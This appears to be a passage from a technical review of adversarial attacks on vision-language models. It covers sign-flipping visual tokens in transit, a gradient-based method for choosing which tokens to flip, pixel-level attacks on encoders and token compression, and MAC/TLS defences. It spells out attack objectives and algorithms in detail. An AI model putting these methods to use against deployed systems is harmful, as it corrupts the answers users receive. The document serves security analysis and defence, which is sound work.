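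The feed-forward step breaks the symmetry in every model. Ngnawé and colleagues give its formula for the Qwen language models, in which each hidden unit computes two numbers, a and b, from the normalised token and outputs

a · b · σ(a),  where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

A flip reverses the signs of a and b, so their product stays the same, but σ(a) becomes 1 − σ(a). The output of a unit with a = 4 and b = 1 goes from 3.93 to 0.07. With a = −4 and b = 1, it goes from −0.07 to −3.93. The flip turns active units off and inactive ones on, without changing the sign of any unit's output.

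A layer can respond very differently to opposite directions. In the layers that create visual spikes in several Qwen language models, Ngnawé and colleagues found a direction that makes the feed-forward step write between −86,000 and −608,000 into a single entry of the token, while the opposite direction produces almost nothing. A flipped token therefore leaves the first layer as −v plus updates that are not simply the reverse of the usual ones, and later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

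### Sign flips in federated learning

Researchers studied sign reversal as an attack on federated learning long before anyone applied it to visual tokens. In federated learning, many devices train one model by sending updates to a server, which averages them. A malicious device can send its update with the sign reversed. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) defines the attack as g_m = −g_b, where g_b is the honest update. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know what the other devices send. Because it requires so little knowledge, the operation also suits a man in the middle without access to the model.

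Averaging limits the damage from reversed updates in federated learning. If all honest updates equal g and a share f of the devices reverse theirs, the average is (1 − 2f)g. With 10% of the devices malicious, the model still moves in the right direction, at 80% of its normal speed. This may be why the attackers in *RSA* (2018) also multiplied the reversed update by four, which changes the average to (1 − 5f)g and stops training when a fifth of the devices are malicious. A language model doesn't weight its visual tokens equally, and attention can give a single flipped token most of the weight.

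The plain version still defeated several defences. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), a defence called Zeno failed because it checked each update on ten samples, too few to tell whether the sign was right. Two other defences did no better than simple averaging. *FedSV* (2025) found sign flipping the most damaging of three attacks and attributed its success partly to the unchanged magnitude, which some defences rely on. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) still describes the attack.

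### Flipping 10% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues first flipped tokens chosen at random.

| Accuracy before → after flipping 10% | OCRBench | MMBench | HallusionBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.9 → 35.7 | 76.5 → 2.0 | 60.0 → 0.0 | 56.4 → 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 → 19.8 | 79.9 → 0.0 | 65.2 → 0.0 | 45.4 → 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0 → 2.0 | 88.4 → 0.2 | 69.6 → 0.1 | 47.3 → 16.7 |
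| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 → 18.0 | 81.0 → 27.2 | 69.1 → 36.1 | 49.9 → 38.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7 → 68.6 | 83.2 → 79.7 | 71.4 → 69.0 | 48.7 → 43.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.6 → 82.3 | 87.0 → 86.5 | 75.1 → 73.4 | 56.6 → 50.5 |

All three Qwen models fall to between 0% and 2% on MMBench and HallusionBench, while the two larger InternVL models lose at most 3.5 points on either. The 4B InternVL model, however, loses 53.8 points on MMBench.

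Zhang and colleagues call sign flip consistently the strongest of the four alterations, and it causes the largest loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other four, all with the 8B or 38B InternVL model, another alteration lowers the score more, but the difference is less than a point and within sampling error. The direction a token moves evidently matters more than the distance, because noise moves tokens much farther than sign flip does and usually does less harm. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute sign flip's strength to the large displacement.

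Flipping tokens does more to the Qwen models than hide the image from them. The 72B model shows this most clearly. It still scores 46.4% on HallusionBench when every visual token is zero, but with only 10% of the tokens flipped, it gets one of the 951 questions right. On MMBench, the flips leave it with three correct answers out of 1,292. Lost content can't explain this, because masking the same share of tokens barely affects the model. The flipped vectors themselves must stop it from giving usable answers.

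InternVL3.5-4B stays above its no-image score on OCRBench, MMBench and MathVista, so it still gets information from the image. But on HallusionBench it scores 36.1%, well below the 55.0% it reaches with every token masked. To produce that score, 34% of its responses would have to be unusable if the rest were only as accurate as answers without an image, or 48% if the rest were as accurate as before the attack. The 8B and 38B models stay far above their no-image scores at this ratio.

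### Reading and mathematics

The Qwen models seem to keep some ability to read but none to solve mathematical problems. The 3B model still scores 35.7% on OCRBench, while its 19.1% on MathVista is close to the 16.6% it gets with every token masked. However, a model could also score on OCRBench by ignoring the question and copying out the text in the image. The same behaviour would score zero on yes-or-no questions, which is consistent with the 3B model's zero on HallusionBench, but only the responses could confirm this.

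The Qwen models score between 14.9% and 20.8% on MathVista at every flip ratio from 10% to 100%. These scores are already at the bottom of the benchmark's scale, so it can't measure how much worse the models become as the attacker flips more tokens.

For the InternVL models, a fairer comparison uses the share of the image's contribution that the attack removes. That contribution is the score without an attack minus the score with every token masked.

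| Share of the image's contribution lost to flipping 10% | OCRBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 80% | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17% | 22% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5% | 22% |

Sign flips damage reading more than mathematics in the 4B model, but the reverse is true in the 38B model, so neither task is generally more fragile. As the share of flipped tokens rises from 10% to 50%, the 38B model's OCRBench score falls from 82.3% to 58.3%, but its MathVista score stays between 50.0% and 51.5%, perhaps because many MathVista questions don't need fine detail. The doubtful MathVista baselines are another reason to be cautious about the differences between the tasks.

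When a high proportion of tokens is flipped, even the robust models stop answering properly. Flipping every token lowers HallusionBench scores to 9.4% for the 4B model, 33.1% for the 8B and 46.8% for the 38B, compared with 53% to 55% when every token is masked.

### Why one InternVL model fails and two do not

The 4B result shows that the InternVL design is not enough to protect a model. The 4B and 8B models share an encoder design, and both language models have 36 layers, but they differ in width and in what they learned. Size alone doesn't protect a model either, since the largest in the study, the 72B Qwen, is among the worst affected.

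Biases could explain the Qwen collapses through cancelling terms like those in the example above, but not the 4B model's result, because its language model has no biases. This could be tested on Qwen by also reversing the first layer's biases for the flipped tokens only, which would make those tokens' queries, keys and values exact negatives of the originals. If accuracy recovered, the biases would be the cause.

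QK-Norm similarly limits attention scores. The Qwen models lack this limit, but the 4B model has it, so it can't be a sufficient defence. The limit is also fairly loose. With gains of 1, scores can reach √128 ≈ 11.3, and a single token with that score, among a thousand others that score 0, would receive about 99% of the attention.

A few tokens with very large norms might also make a model fragile. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that attention sinks have unusually large norms in both vision encoders and language models. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that the sinks have their largest values in the same few entries as the token that opens the text. If a model relied on such tokens, reversing their sign could disturb every token that attends to them.

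The number of failures is evidence against this explanation, which assumes that each image has only a few critical tokens. If an image has n critical tokens and the attacker flips a random 10% of all its tokens, the probability that no critical token is flipped is 0.9ⁿ. The 7B Qwen model answered 620 HallusionBench questions correctly before the attack and none after it. For the expected number of remaining correct answers to be below one, n has to be at least 62.

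InternVL3.5-4B needs fewer critical tokens, but its results don't fit the pattern. It keeps 22% of its OCRBench score, which would correspond to about 14 critical tokens. Its accuracy with 20% of the tokens flipped should then be about 3%, but it is 11.5%. Variation in the number of critical tokens between images could explain part of the gap.

Typical token length doesn't separate the fragile models from the robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues report lengths of about 20, 24 and 58 for InternVL3.5-4B, 8B and 38B. The length for the robust 38B model is close to the average of 57 that Li and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-VL. How often a model forms visual spikes on ordinary photographs doesn't separate them either. The 8B model forms them on most images and the 38B on fewer than 2%, yet both withstand the attack.

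Flipping the sign of visual tokens might, however, create spikes that do not normally occur. In Qwen3-4B, the language model of InternVL3.5-4B, the feed-forward steps of the second and third layers can write values of up to 8,850 and 7,635 into one entry of a token that points in a particular direction. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close InternVL's visual tokens come to these directions. Even the closest tokens have negative cosines, −0.27 and −0.35, so the layers write almost nothing. A flip would make the cosines positive. If the written value grows with the square of the cosine, which is a standard approximation, flipped tokens would receive values of at least several hundred.

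The same calculation for the 8B model gives a much larger value, about 90,000, although the attack barely harms that model. The spikes may be harmless or even helpful. A token with one enormous entry is almost the same after RMSNorm whatever its other entries are, so a large spike would hide the reversed content. The calculation is rough, because the cosines for the 4B model come from only five images and a flipped token is no longer an exact negative after the first layer. Recording entry 4 in the 4B model and entry 2,276 in the 8B model during an attack would show whether the spikes occur.

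Testing other existing models could narrow down the causes. Qwen3-VL-4B has the same base language model as InternVL3.5-4B but a different encoder and different training. If it also collapsed, the base model would be the likely source of the weakness. InternVL3-14B combines InternVL's approach with a Qwen2.5 language model. If it withstood the attack, biases and the lack of QK-Norm would not be enough to cause a collapse.

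### How the attacker chooses tokens

Random selection gives every token the same chance, whether it shows the total on the receipt or an empty corner. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a method that looks for the tokens whose alteration matters most. Without access to the model, the attacker can't measure the effect on the answer, so the method uses a substitute that needs only the intercepted matrix V:

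Attn(V) = softmax( VVᵀ / √d ) V

Each token serves as its own query, key and value. The formula has no learned matrices, RMSNorm, position encoding or causal mask, and it leaves out the question. The attacker looks for the flips that change the formula's output the most.

Trying every set of 122 tokens on the receipt would be impossible. The method instead gives each token a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and replaces the flip with a gradual version:

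ṽᵢ = (1 − 2wᵢ) vᵢ

A weight of 0 leaves the token alone, 0.5 turns it into the zero vector and 1 flips it. The attacker can now compute how a small change in each weight affects the objective

L(w) = ‖Attn(Ṽ) − Attn(V)‖² − λ Σᵢ wᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖²

The attention term is the sum of the squared changes in all entries of the output. The other term is a penalty on choosing long tokens, and λ sets its strength. The algorithm, a form of projected gradient ascent, works as follows:

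1. Give every token the same weight, k/L, where k is the number of tokens the attacker may flip. For the receipt, this is 122/1,225, or about 0.1.
2. Compute the gradient of L and add 0.05 times the gradient to the weights.
3. Clip the weights to the range from 0 to 1, rescale them so that they add up to k, and clip them again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 30 rounds.
5. Select the k tokens with the largest weights and flip them completely.

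Zhang and colleagues tested this selection only with sign flips.

### An example with three tokens

The penalty is there because the attention term favours long tokens. With the tokens (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and d = 2, the output for (2, 0) is (1.72, 0.23) before any flip. Flipping that token changes its output to (−1.85, 0.07), a squared change of 12.79. The squared changes for the other two tokens are 0.54 and 0.63, for a total of 13.95. The table compares this with the other two possible flips.

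| Token flipped | Squared length | Attention term | Attention term with equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 13.95 | 4.70 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 5.94 | 5.20 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.63 | 4.70 |

Without rescaling, flipping the longest token scores more than eight times as high as flipping the shortest. In each case, over 90% of the total comes from the flipped token's own output, so the attention term is a poor measure of the effect on other tokens. If the attacker first scales all three tokens to length √2, as RMSNorm would with gains of 1, the long token loses its advantage and (1, 1), which resembles both of the others, scores highest (last column).

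Zhang and colleagues trace the bias to the similarity matrix VVᵀ. Their proof puts an upper limit on how much this matrix can change when a token moves a given distance, which doesn't show that longer tokens cause larger changes. In the example, the squared change in VVᵀ is 32 for (2, 0) and 40 for (1, 1). The preference for (2, 0) comes mainly from the final multiplication by V, where long tokens count for more because their entries are larger.

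The penalty is too weak to change the ranking here. The method sets λ so that, at the start, the penalty's average gradient is half that of the attention term. With a budget of one token, each weight starts at 1/3 and the attention gradients are 9.0, 5.0 and 1.2, so λ is 7.6 and the net gradients are 4.7, 2.9 and 0.1. After one round, the weights are about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.25, so the longest token is already ahead. For a flip of (1, 1) to score higher than a flip of (2, 0), λ would have to exceed 28.

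### The method at realistic token lengths

Real visual tokens are much longer than those in the example, which makes the problem worse. For a token of length 57 in the 7B Qwen model, the score with itself is 57²/√3,584 ≈ 54. Another token of the same length at a cosine of 0.5 gets 27. After the exponential, the token gives itself practically all the weight, unless others are nearly parallel to it or much longer. If every token attended only to itself, the attention term would shrink to

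Σᵢ ‖(1 − 2wᵢ)vᵢ − vᵢ‖² = 4 Σᵢ wᵢ² ‖vᵢ‖²

This measures length and contains no information about how tokens interact. The penalty is also proportional to squared length, so at the start it would halve every gradient and leave the order unchanged.

The step size of 0.05 is another problem. Under the same approximation, the net gradient at a weight of 0.1 is 0.4‖vᵢ‖², or about 1,300 for a token of length 57, so one step would add 65 to a weight that can't exceed 1. Clipping would set every weight to 1, rescaling would return them all to 0.1, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between tokens. The experiments may have averaged the squared changes or scaled the gradients in a way the printed algorithm leaves out, which could be checked in the code.

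An attacker could avoid most of these difficulties by scaling all tokens to the same length before computing the objective. This scaling requires no access to the model and resembles what the language model's first RMSNorm does anyway.

### What selection adds

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested the two terms on OCRBench.

| OCRBench accuracy with 10% flipped | Random | Attention term only | Attention term and penalty |
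|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.7 | 34.6 | 30.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 18.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 |

The attention term alone lowers accuracy by 1.1 and 1.7 points, differences too small to distinguish from chance in single runs. The penalty lowers it by another 4.1 points on the Qwen model but only 0.6 on InternVL. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) independently reports that language models largely disregard the tokens with the highest activations in the vision encoder, so avoiding long tokens might help by not wasting part of the budget on them. The ablation can't show whether the attention formula contributes anything, because it doesn't include selection by length alone or with equalised lengths.

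Selected flips give lower accuracy than random ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the same accuracy in four and higher accuracy in four. The median difference is 0.57 points in the attacker's favor. If selection made no difference and the results were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. The results aren't quite independent, but selection probably has a small effect.

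The median somewhat understates the method's effect, because random flips had already brought the Qwen models close to their lowest possible scores on most benchmarks. In the 14 combinations where accuracy still had room to fall, the median additional loss is 2.3 points. The additional losses are most consistent on OCRBench, where accuracy falls further in five of the six models and stays at 2.0% in the other, and for InternVL3.5-4B, which loses another 2.2 to 5.8 points on every benchmark.

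An attacker could get the same result by flipping slightly more tokens at random instead of selecting them. Interpolating between the OCRBench results for 10% and 20% suggests that flipping a selected 10% of tokens does as much damage as flipping a random 12% to 15%, or about 25 to 60 extra tokens on the receipt. Selection also adds almost nothing to the study's headline figure, the 88.31 points that the 72B Qwen model loses on MMBench. Random flips account for 88.16 of those points.

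Selecting which tokens to flip adds by far the most damage for InternVL3.5-38B on HallusionBench, where accuracy is 73.40% with random flips and 52.31% with selected ones, a difference of 21.09 points. Flipping a random 90% of the tokens lowers accuracy to about the same level. Zhang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the method finds vulnerable tokens. On the other three benchmarks, however, selection lowers the same model's accuracy by 1.1 points on one and 0.2 on another, and raises it by 1.2 on the third.

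The score itself is also suspect. A score of 52.31% isn't possible on 951 questions, since 497 correct answers give 52.26% and 498 give 52.37%. The run may have lost some questions, or the figure may be an average or a typo. The 72B Qwen model's 0.08% on HallusionBench is also impossible with 951 questions, though it matches one correct answer out of MMBench's 1,292. Without the 21-point outlier, the average gain from selection falls from 2.1 points to 1.3.

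## Attackers who can change only the image

An attacker who gives the phone a doctored picture of the receipt can corrupt the picture's visual tokens without access to the link to the server. The phone encodes the picture as usual, so encrypting the link doesn't help because the tokens are already corrupted before they are sent.

The attacker has to find pixel changes that move the encoder's output, which usually takes a copy of the encoder or of a similar one. With a copy, the attacker can compute how the output responds to each pixel and look for a solution to

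maximise D( E(x + δ), E(x) )  subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

Here x is the image, δ the change, E the encoder and D a measure of how much the two outputs differ. The usual method takes many small gradient steps and clips the result to the limit ε after each one, much like the central study's search for tokens to flip. Papers write ε as a fraction of the colour scale, which runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each red, green and blue value move by at most 4. Changes this small are hard to see, even though all 2.9 million values of the receipt may change at once.

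| | Attacker on the link | Attacker with only the image |
|---|---|---|
| Must be able to change | Tokens in transit | The picture before encoding |
| Needs to know | Where each token begins and ends | The encoder's weights, or those of a similar encoder |
| Limit | 10% of tokens, each changed by any amount | A small change per colour value, usually in every pixel |
| Tokens altered on the receipt | 122 | Up to 1,225 |

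### VT-Attack

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of image attacks aimed specifically at the encoded tokens. Its method, VT-Attack, sums three objectives. The first pushes each token away from its original value. A token can move a long way and still resemble its old neighbours, so the second objective groups the original tokens into clusters, which tend to correspond to objects or regions, and pushes each token away from the centre of its cluster. The third makes the image's overall summary vector match its caption less well.

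They tested eight models on 1,000 photographs with a limit of 8/255 and asked for one-sentence descriptions. They scored each description by its similarity to the original photograph, measured with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. The eight models scored between 30.4 and 32.6 on unaltered images and between 16.8 and 20.6 on attacked ones. LLaVA fell from 31.94 to 20.33 and described a dog as a person holding a cellphone. Small random noise lowered its score only to 31.65, so the damage depends on choosing the right changes.

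Wang and colleagues say the attack needs only the image encoder, but its caption objective also uses CLIP's text encoder. That objective adds little, since LLaVA's score still falls to 20.55 without it.

The attack also works on questions the attacker hasn't seen. On Otter, another of the eight models, it produced wrong answers to 91% of captioning requests, 72% of simple questions and 83% of requests for detail. An older method that optimises the image through the whole model produced wrong answers to 81% of captioning requests but only 14% of simple questions, slightly more than the 11% that Otter got wrong with random noise.

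### VEAttack and its percentages

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters an image solely to minimise the cosine similarity between the encoder's patch vectors and those of the original image. It uses no text. The main tests covered OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, with pixel changes limited to 2/255 and 4/255.

According to the abstract, performance fell by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on visual question answering. Both are relative drops at the 4/255 limit, averaged over the three models.

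| Benchmark and score | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | Relative fall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

CIDEr compares a caption's wording with captions that people wrote. The score isn't a percentage and can exceed 100, so its fall can't be stated in percentage points. The TextVQA score falls by 25.2 points. In the abstract, "visual question answering" refers only to TextVQA, and the relative loss on the more general VQAv2 is much smaller.

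Mei and colleagues suggest that question answering suffers less than captioning because the model attends more to the question and less to the image. They measured the share of attention on the image at 0.10 for captioning and 0.08 for VQAv2, which seems too small a difference to explain much. A simpler explanation is that answers are much easier to guess than captions. The models' VQAv2 scores without images would show how much of the remaining 36.3% comes from guessing.

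The scores on unaltered images come from the full datasets, while those on attacked images come from 500 randomly chosen images. This difference adds far too little uncertainty to matter for drops this large.

Mei and colleagues also reran VT-Attack under the same limits. At 4/255, VEAttack does more damage to captions, with a CIDEr score of 5.8 compared with 18.0 for VT-Attack, and slightly more on TextVQA. VT-Attack does more damage on VQAv2, where it reduces accuracy to 26.5%.

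The damage depends heavily on the choice of D. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, maximising the ordinary distance between the old and new vectors reduced the CIDEr score to 39.6, while changing the vectors' direction reduced it to 7.1. Mei and colleagues argue that a large distance can come from a few entries to which the projector barely responds. It can also come from a change of length, and the language model's RMSNorm removes much of the effect of length. Consistent with this, reversing a token in the central study usually did more harm than moving it much farther with noise.

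A change in the encoder's output still has to pass through the projector. For a projector that consists of a single matrix W, Mei and colleagues prove that

change in the visual tokens ≥ σ_min(W) · change in the encoder's output

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If it is above zero, the projector can't cancel the attack. The proof doesn't cover LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers. It doesn't carry over to the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL either. Their projectors turn 5,120 numbers into 2,048 and 3,584 respectively, so they must map some different inputs to the same output. An attacker with the public weights could avoid the problem by including the projector in E.

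### When the attacker has only a similar encoder

An image tuned to one encoder may have little effect on another. Mei and colleagues raised the limit to 16/255, computed changes on standard CLIP and tested them on models with other encoders. The changes lowered the captioning score of Qwen-VL, an early ancestor of Qwen2.5-VL, from 138.5 to 131.2. Images computed on FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist such changes, lowered it to 101.4. MiniGPT-4's score fell from 96.7 to 55.2 with the images computed on standard CLIP and to 8.9 with those computed on FARE. Apparently, changes affect a resistant encoder only if they distort features that other encoders also use.

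In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues build a stand-in for the unknown projector. They train it on a public encoder to capture how image vectors relate to text, then optimise the image against the encoder and stand-in together. They report that this attack, which uses no access to the target models, lowers captioning metrics by an average of 58.37% and question-answering accuracy by an average of 31.63%. An attacker can therefore succeed without the target's encoder, but having it makes the attack much more reliable.

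### Images that make a model discard the wrong tokens

Many systems save computation by discarding most visual tokens, which gives an image attacker another target. FastV, a common method, ranks the tokens after an early layer of the language model by the attention they receive from the text:

sⱼ = average of aᵢⱼ over the chosen text tokens i

It keeps the highest-scoring share r of the tokens and removes the rest. With r = 0.2, it keeps 245 of the receipt's 1,225 tokens. If the token with the total drops from rank 240 to rank 250, later layers can no longer attend to it, even if its content is intact.

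Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, showed that random image noise can disrupt this ranking. The noise reduced accuracy more in compressed models than in uncompressed ones. When the compressed model used the ranking from the clean image, it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The noise had mainly changed which tokens were kept and had affected their content much less.

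Their compression-aware attack exploits this deliberately. It alters only the parts of the image that the model ranks as least important, removing any useful content from them and raising their tokens above those of the important parts in the ranking. A model that keeps all tokens can still use the evidence in the unaltered parts, but a compressed model is left mostly with altered background. The table gives the result for Qwen2.5-VL on POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects.

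| POPE accuracy | All tokens | 20% kept by FastV |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| Altered image | 87.5% | 6.1% |

Across the models, benchmarks and compression methods, altering the images reduced accuracy by 8.01% without compression and by 56.60% with it. Each reduction is relative to accuracy on the original images in the same mode, so the second figure excludes accuracy lost to compression alone.

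A score of 6.1% is far below what guessing would achieve. If the model answered "no" whenever it couldn't see the object, it would score this low only if the correct answer to nearly all the test questions was "yes". Otherwise, the model must have been misled or have given many unusable responses.

These results assume an attacker who knows the model, the question and the compression settings. The limit of 32/255 is also eight times VEAttack's larger limit, though it applies only to the unimportant regions. For an attacker without access to the target, *Less Is More* adds a border that makes up about 30% of the enlarged image. The border's pixels may take any value, and the picture inside may change by up to 16/255. On these altered images, models kept 81% to 89% of their uncompressed accuracy, and the share they kept under compression was 30 points lower on average. A patterned border is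 visible, so this result doesn't show that subtle alterations work without access to the target.

### Failures that appear only under compression

Two papers from September 2026 give the attacker less access and a stricter limit on pixel changes. Their attacks use only the vision encoder, without knowledge of the question or the compression method. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present CIRA, an attack that reverses the encoder's ranking of the tokens while keeping the vectors of the demoted tokens close to their original direction. They count a failure only if the model answers correctly on the original image both with and without compression, and answers correctly on the altered image only without compression.

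On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, CIRA caused compression-specific failures in 20.35% of cases, averaged over three benchmarks, four compression methods and four token budgets. The rate was 12.04% when compression kept 192 of the model's 576 tokens and 28.78% when it kept 32. With all tokens kept, CIRA made 6.92% of the previously correct answers wrong. VEAttack made 45.95% wrong with all tokens but caused compression-specific failures in only 5.49% of cases, partly because an answer that is already wrong with all tokens can't count as one.

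Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tokens causes the failures. They took VEAttack images that failed only under compression and swapped a few of the kept tokens for discarded ones. Swapping 7.5% of the kept tokens repaired 42.0% of the failures when the swaps were chosen using the correct answer, and 17.4% when they were random. The altered image and the number of tokens were the same in both cases, so it matters which tokens are kept.

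The other paper, *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a limit of 2/255. Its attack, FATA, lowers the encoder's attention to the 64 most prominent tokens while preserving those tokens' direction. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.3% of its full-token accuracy, but 22.1% of the eligible answers became wrong under compression. The test used only questions that the model had answered wrongly when shown a black image, which excludes many that it could answer correctly by guessing.

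The ablation makes the 22.1% less impressive. When Yan and colleagues dropped the attention objective and only preserved the tokens' direction, 14.5% of the answers still became wrong. That version starts from random noise and tries to keep the important tokens unchanged, so its output is close to a lightly noised image. Roughly two-thirds of the failures may therefore occur because almost any small change to the image can alter answers after compression, with only the remaining 7.6 points coming from suppressing attention.

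The compression was also artificial in that the test copied the retained vectors back into all 576 positions, whereas a deployed system would normally send a shorter sequence.

FATA had larger effects on newer models. A version adapted to InternVL3.5-8B, one of the models in the central study, kept 93.94% of full-token accuracy and caused 40.38% conditional failures when only a ninth or an eighteenth of the tokens were left. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 99.3% and 46.43%. Cutting this many tokens does severe damage even without an attack, lowering InternVL's average accuracy on original images from 90.5% to 66.4%.

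The two September papers share five authors, so they don't count as independent confirmation. Their reruns of the January attack from *Less Is More* also produced very different rates of compression-specific failure, 3.24% in one and 15.7% in the other. The papers use different questions, compression methods and token budgets, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

Compression doesn't always help the attacker. In *Less Is More*, Qwen2.5-VL under an ordinary attack scored 20.5% accuracy on MME with all its tokens and 32.7% with FastV, which discards some of them. An image tuned to the full model may lose some of its effect when the model discards tokens. Li and colleagues also cite other work in which compression made models more robust.

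### Why the two budgets have no common scale

The central study's budget limits only the number of altered tokens, whereas a pixel limit restricts the size of each colour change and allows every pixel to change. An image attack that moves all 1,225 tokens of the receipt has a token manipulation ratio of 1, even if each token barely moves. Probably no pixel change could reproduce an attack that reverses 122 tokens, because it is unlikely that any image would produce exactly those reversed tokens and leave the other 1,103 untouched.

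Even if an attacker changes pixels in only a tenth of the image, the encoder spreads the effect to tokens outside that area. The size of the pixel change also doesn't determine how much the tokens change. The same 4/255 change can shift the output of standard CLIP a lot and that of a resistant encoder much less.

The published percentages are also hard to compare. VEAttack's 75.7% relative fall on TextVQA is a loss of 25.2 points, while the central study's largest loss, 88.31 points on MMBench, is a relative fall of 99.9%. The studies also use different models and questions, and their attackers have different knowledge.

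A fair experiment would run both attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B with the same OCRBench and MMBench questions, and give both attackers access to the encoder and projector. The image attack would run at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and the experimenter would record how much each visual token's direction and length changed. The experimenter would then copy a random 10% of the altered tokens into the otherwise intact sequence and compare the accuracy with the result of flipping the tokens at the same positions. Both runs would meet the token budget, so any difference would come from the kind of change. Copying in all the altered tokens would show how much the image attack gains from reaching the whole sequence. Runs with random pixel noise and with no image would give the reference scores.

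## Detecting and blocking altered tokens

A server can detect altered tokens by verifying a cryptographic tag that only someone with a secret key could have computed, or by examining the tokens for anything unusual. Verifying the tag detects any change, however small, made after the sender computed it, but does not detect the effects of a doctored picture. Examining the tokens could in principle detect both, but it misses some alterations and raises false alarms.

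### How a tag exposes a change

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag t that the sender computes from the message and a secret key K:

t = MAC(K, message)

The server uses the same key to recompute the tag from the message it received, then compares the two tags. An attacker without the key can't compute the right tag for an altered message. With a 16-byte tag, a blind guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being correct.

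Authenticated encryption, which TLS 1.3 always uses for data, adds such a tag and also hides the content. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, states that the protocol should protect a connection even if the attacker controls the whole network. For the receipt's 1,225 tokens, it works as follows:

1. The phone and the server agree on secret keys in an opening exchange, the handshake, in which the server normally proves its identity with a certificate.
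2. The phone cuts the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes. Four tokens of the 3B Qwen model fill one record, so the receipt needs 307.
3. Both sides count the records. The phone combines each record's number with a secret starting value to form a nonce, a value it uses only once under the same key.
4. The cipher takes the key, the nonce, the record and the record's header, the four inputs that Packt's *15.6 AEAD in TLS 1.3* lists, and produces the encrypted record with its tag.
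5. The server forms the same nonce from its own count and verifies the tag before it passes the record on.

If the attacker reverses a token's sign or swaps two tokens within a record, the encrypted bytes change and the tag no longer matches. Swapping two whole records leaves their bytes intact, but the server checks them with the wrong record numbers, so the tags fail too. The numbering also exposes a missing or repeated record. OpenJDK's *JDK 8235311*, a bug report on Java's implementation, quotes the rule that a record failing the check must cause a fatal error.

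The token manipulation ratio doesn't matter here, because altering one number in one token ends the connection just as altering all 1,225 tokens does. The attacker can still interrupt the service. The tags and other additions come to 22 bytes per record, or 0.13% of the receipt's data.

### Stored tokens and decrypting proxies

TLS protects tokens only until the receiving machine decrypts them. Tokens in a cache need a tag of their own, which the encoder service could compute as

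t = MAC(K, image hash, grid dimensions, V)

The machine that runs the language model would verify the tag each time it loads the tokens. Including the hash ties the tokens to one image, so an attacker can't replace them with another image's genuine tokens. Including the grid dimensions lets the check detect a change from 35 × 35 to 49 × 25. An ordinary hash of V would not be enough, because anyone who can replace the tokens in the cache can usually replace the hash too. For the same reason, anyone who can write to the cache must not have access to the key.

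A similar tag helps against a proxy that decrypts traffic and encrypts it again. If the phone and the language-model machine share a key that the proxy lacks, the phone can use it to tag the tokens inside the encrypted connection. The tag should also cover the question and a number that changes with every request. Otherwise, the proxy could reuse the tokens and valid tag from an old receipt.

A tag doesn't help if the attacker controls the phone, because the phone will compute a valid tag for altered tokens. Client authentication is optional in TLS, so a server that doesn't require it can't identify the connecting device. Requiring it would keep out unregistered devices, but it wouldn't prove that a registered device ran the encoder correctly. A server component that alters tokens after the final check also escapes detection. Zhou and colleagues point out that operators filter and control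 access to a model's output but often treat its visual tokens as temporary data.

### Can small devices afford it?

Yousefi and Debroy argue that conventional security mechanisms burden devices with little energy. Their examples are fully homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, which allow computation on data that the computing machine can't read. Both use far more resources than TLS, so the argument doesn't show that a phone or camera has too little energy to compute a tag.

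*Atlas* (2026), a study of authentication between devices from different manufacturers, measured the delay and processor load that TLS adds to MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. TLS added an average of 16 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4, 10 ms on a Raspberry Pi Zero W and 24 ms on an ESP32 microcontroller. Processor load rose by 4.14% on the Pi 4 and 0.4% on the Zero W. The longest delay, 24 ms, is 1.4% of the 1,738 ms that Zhang and colleagues give for sending the receipt's tokens over 5G.

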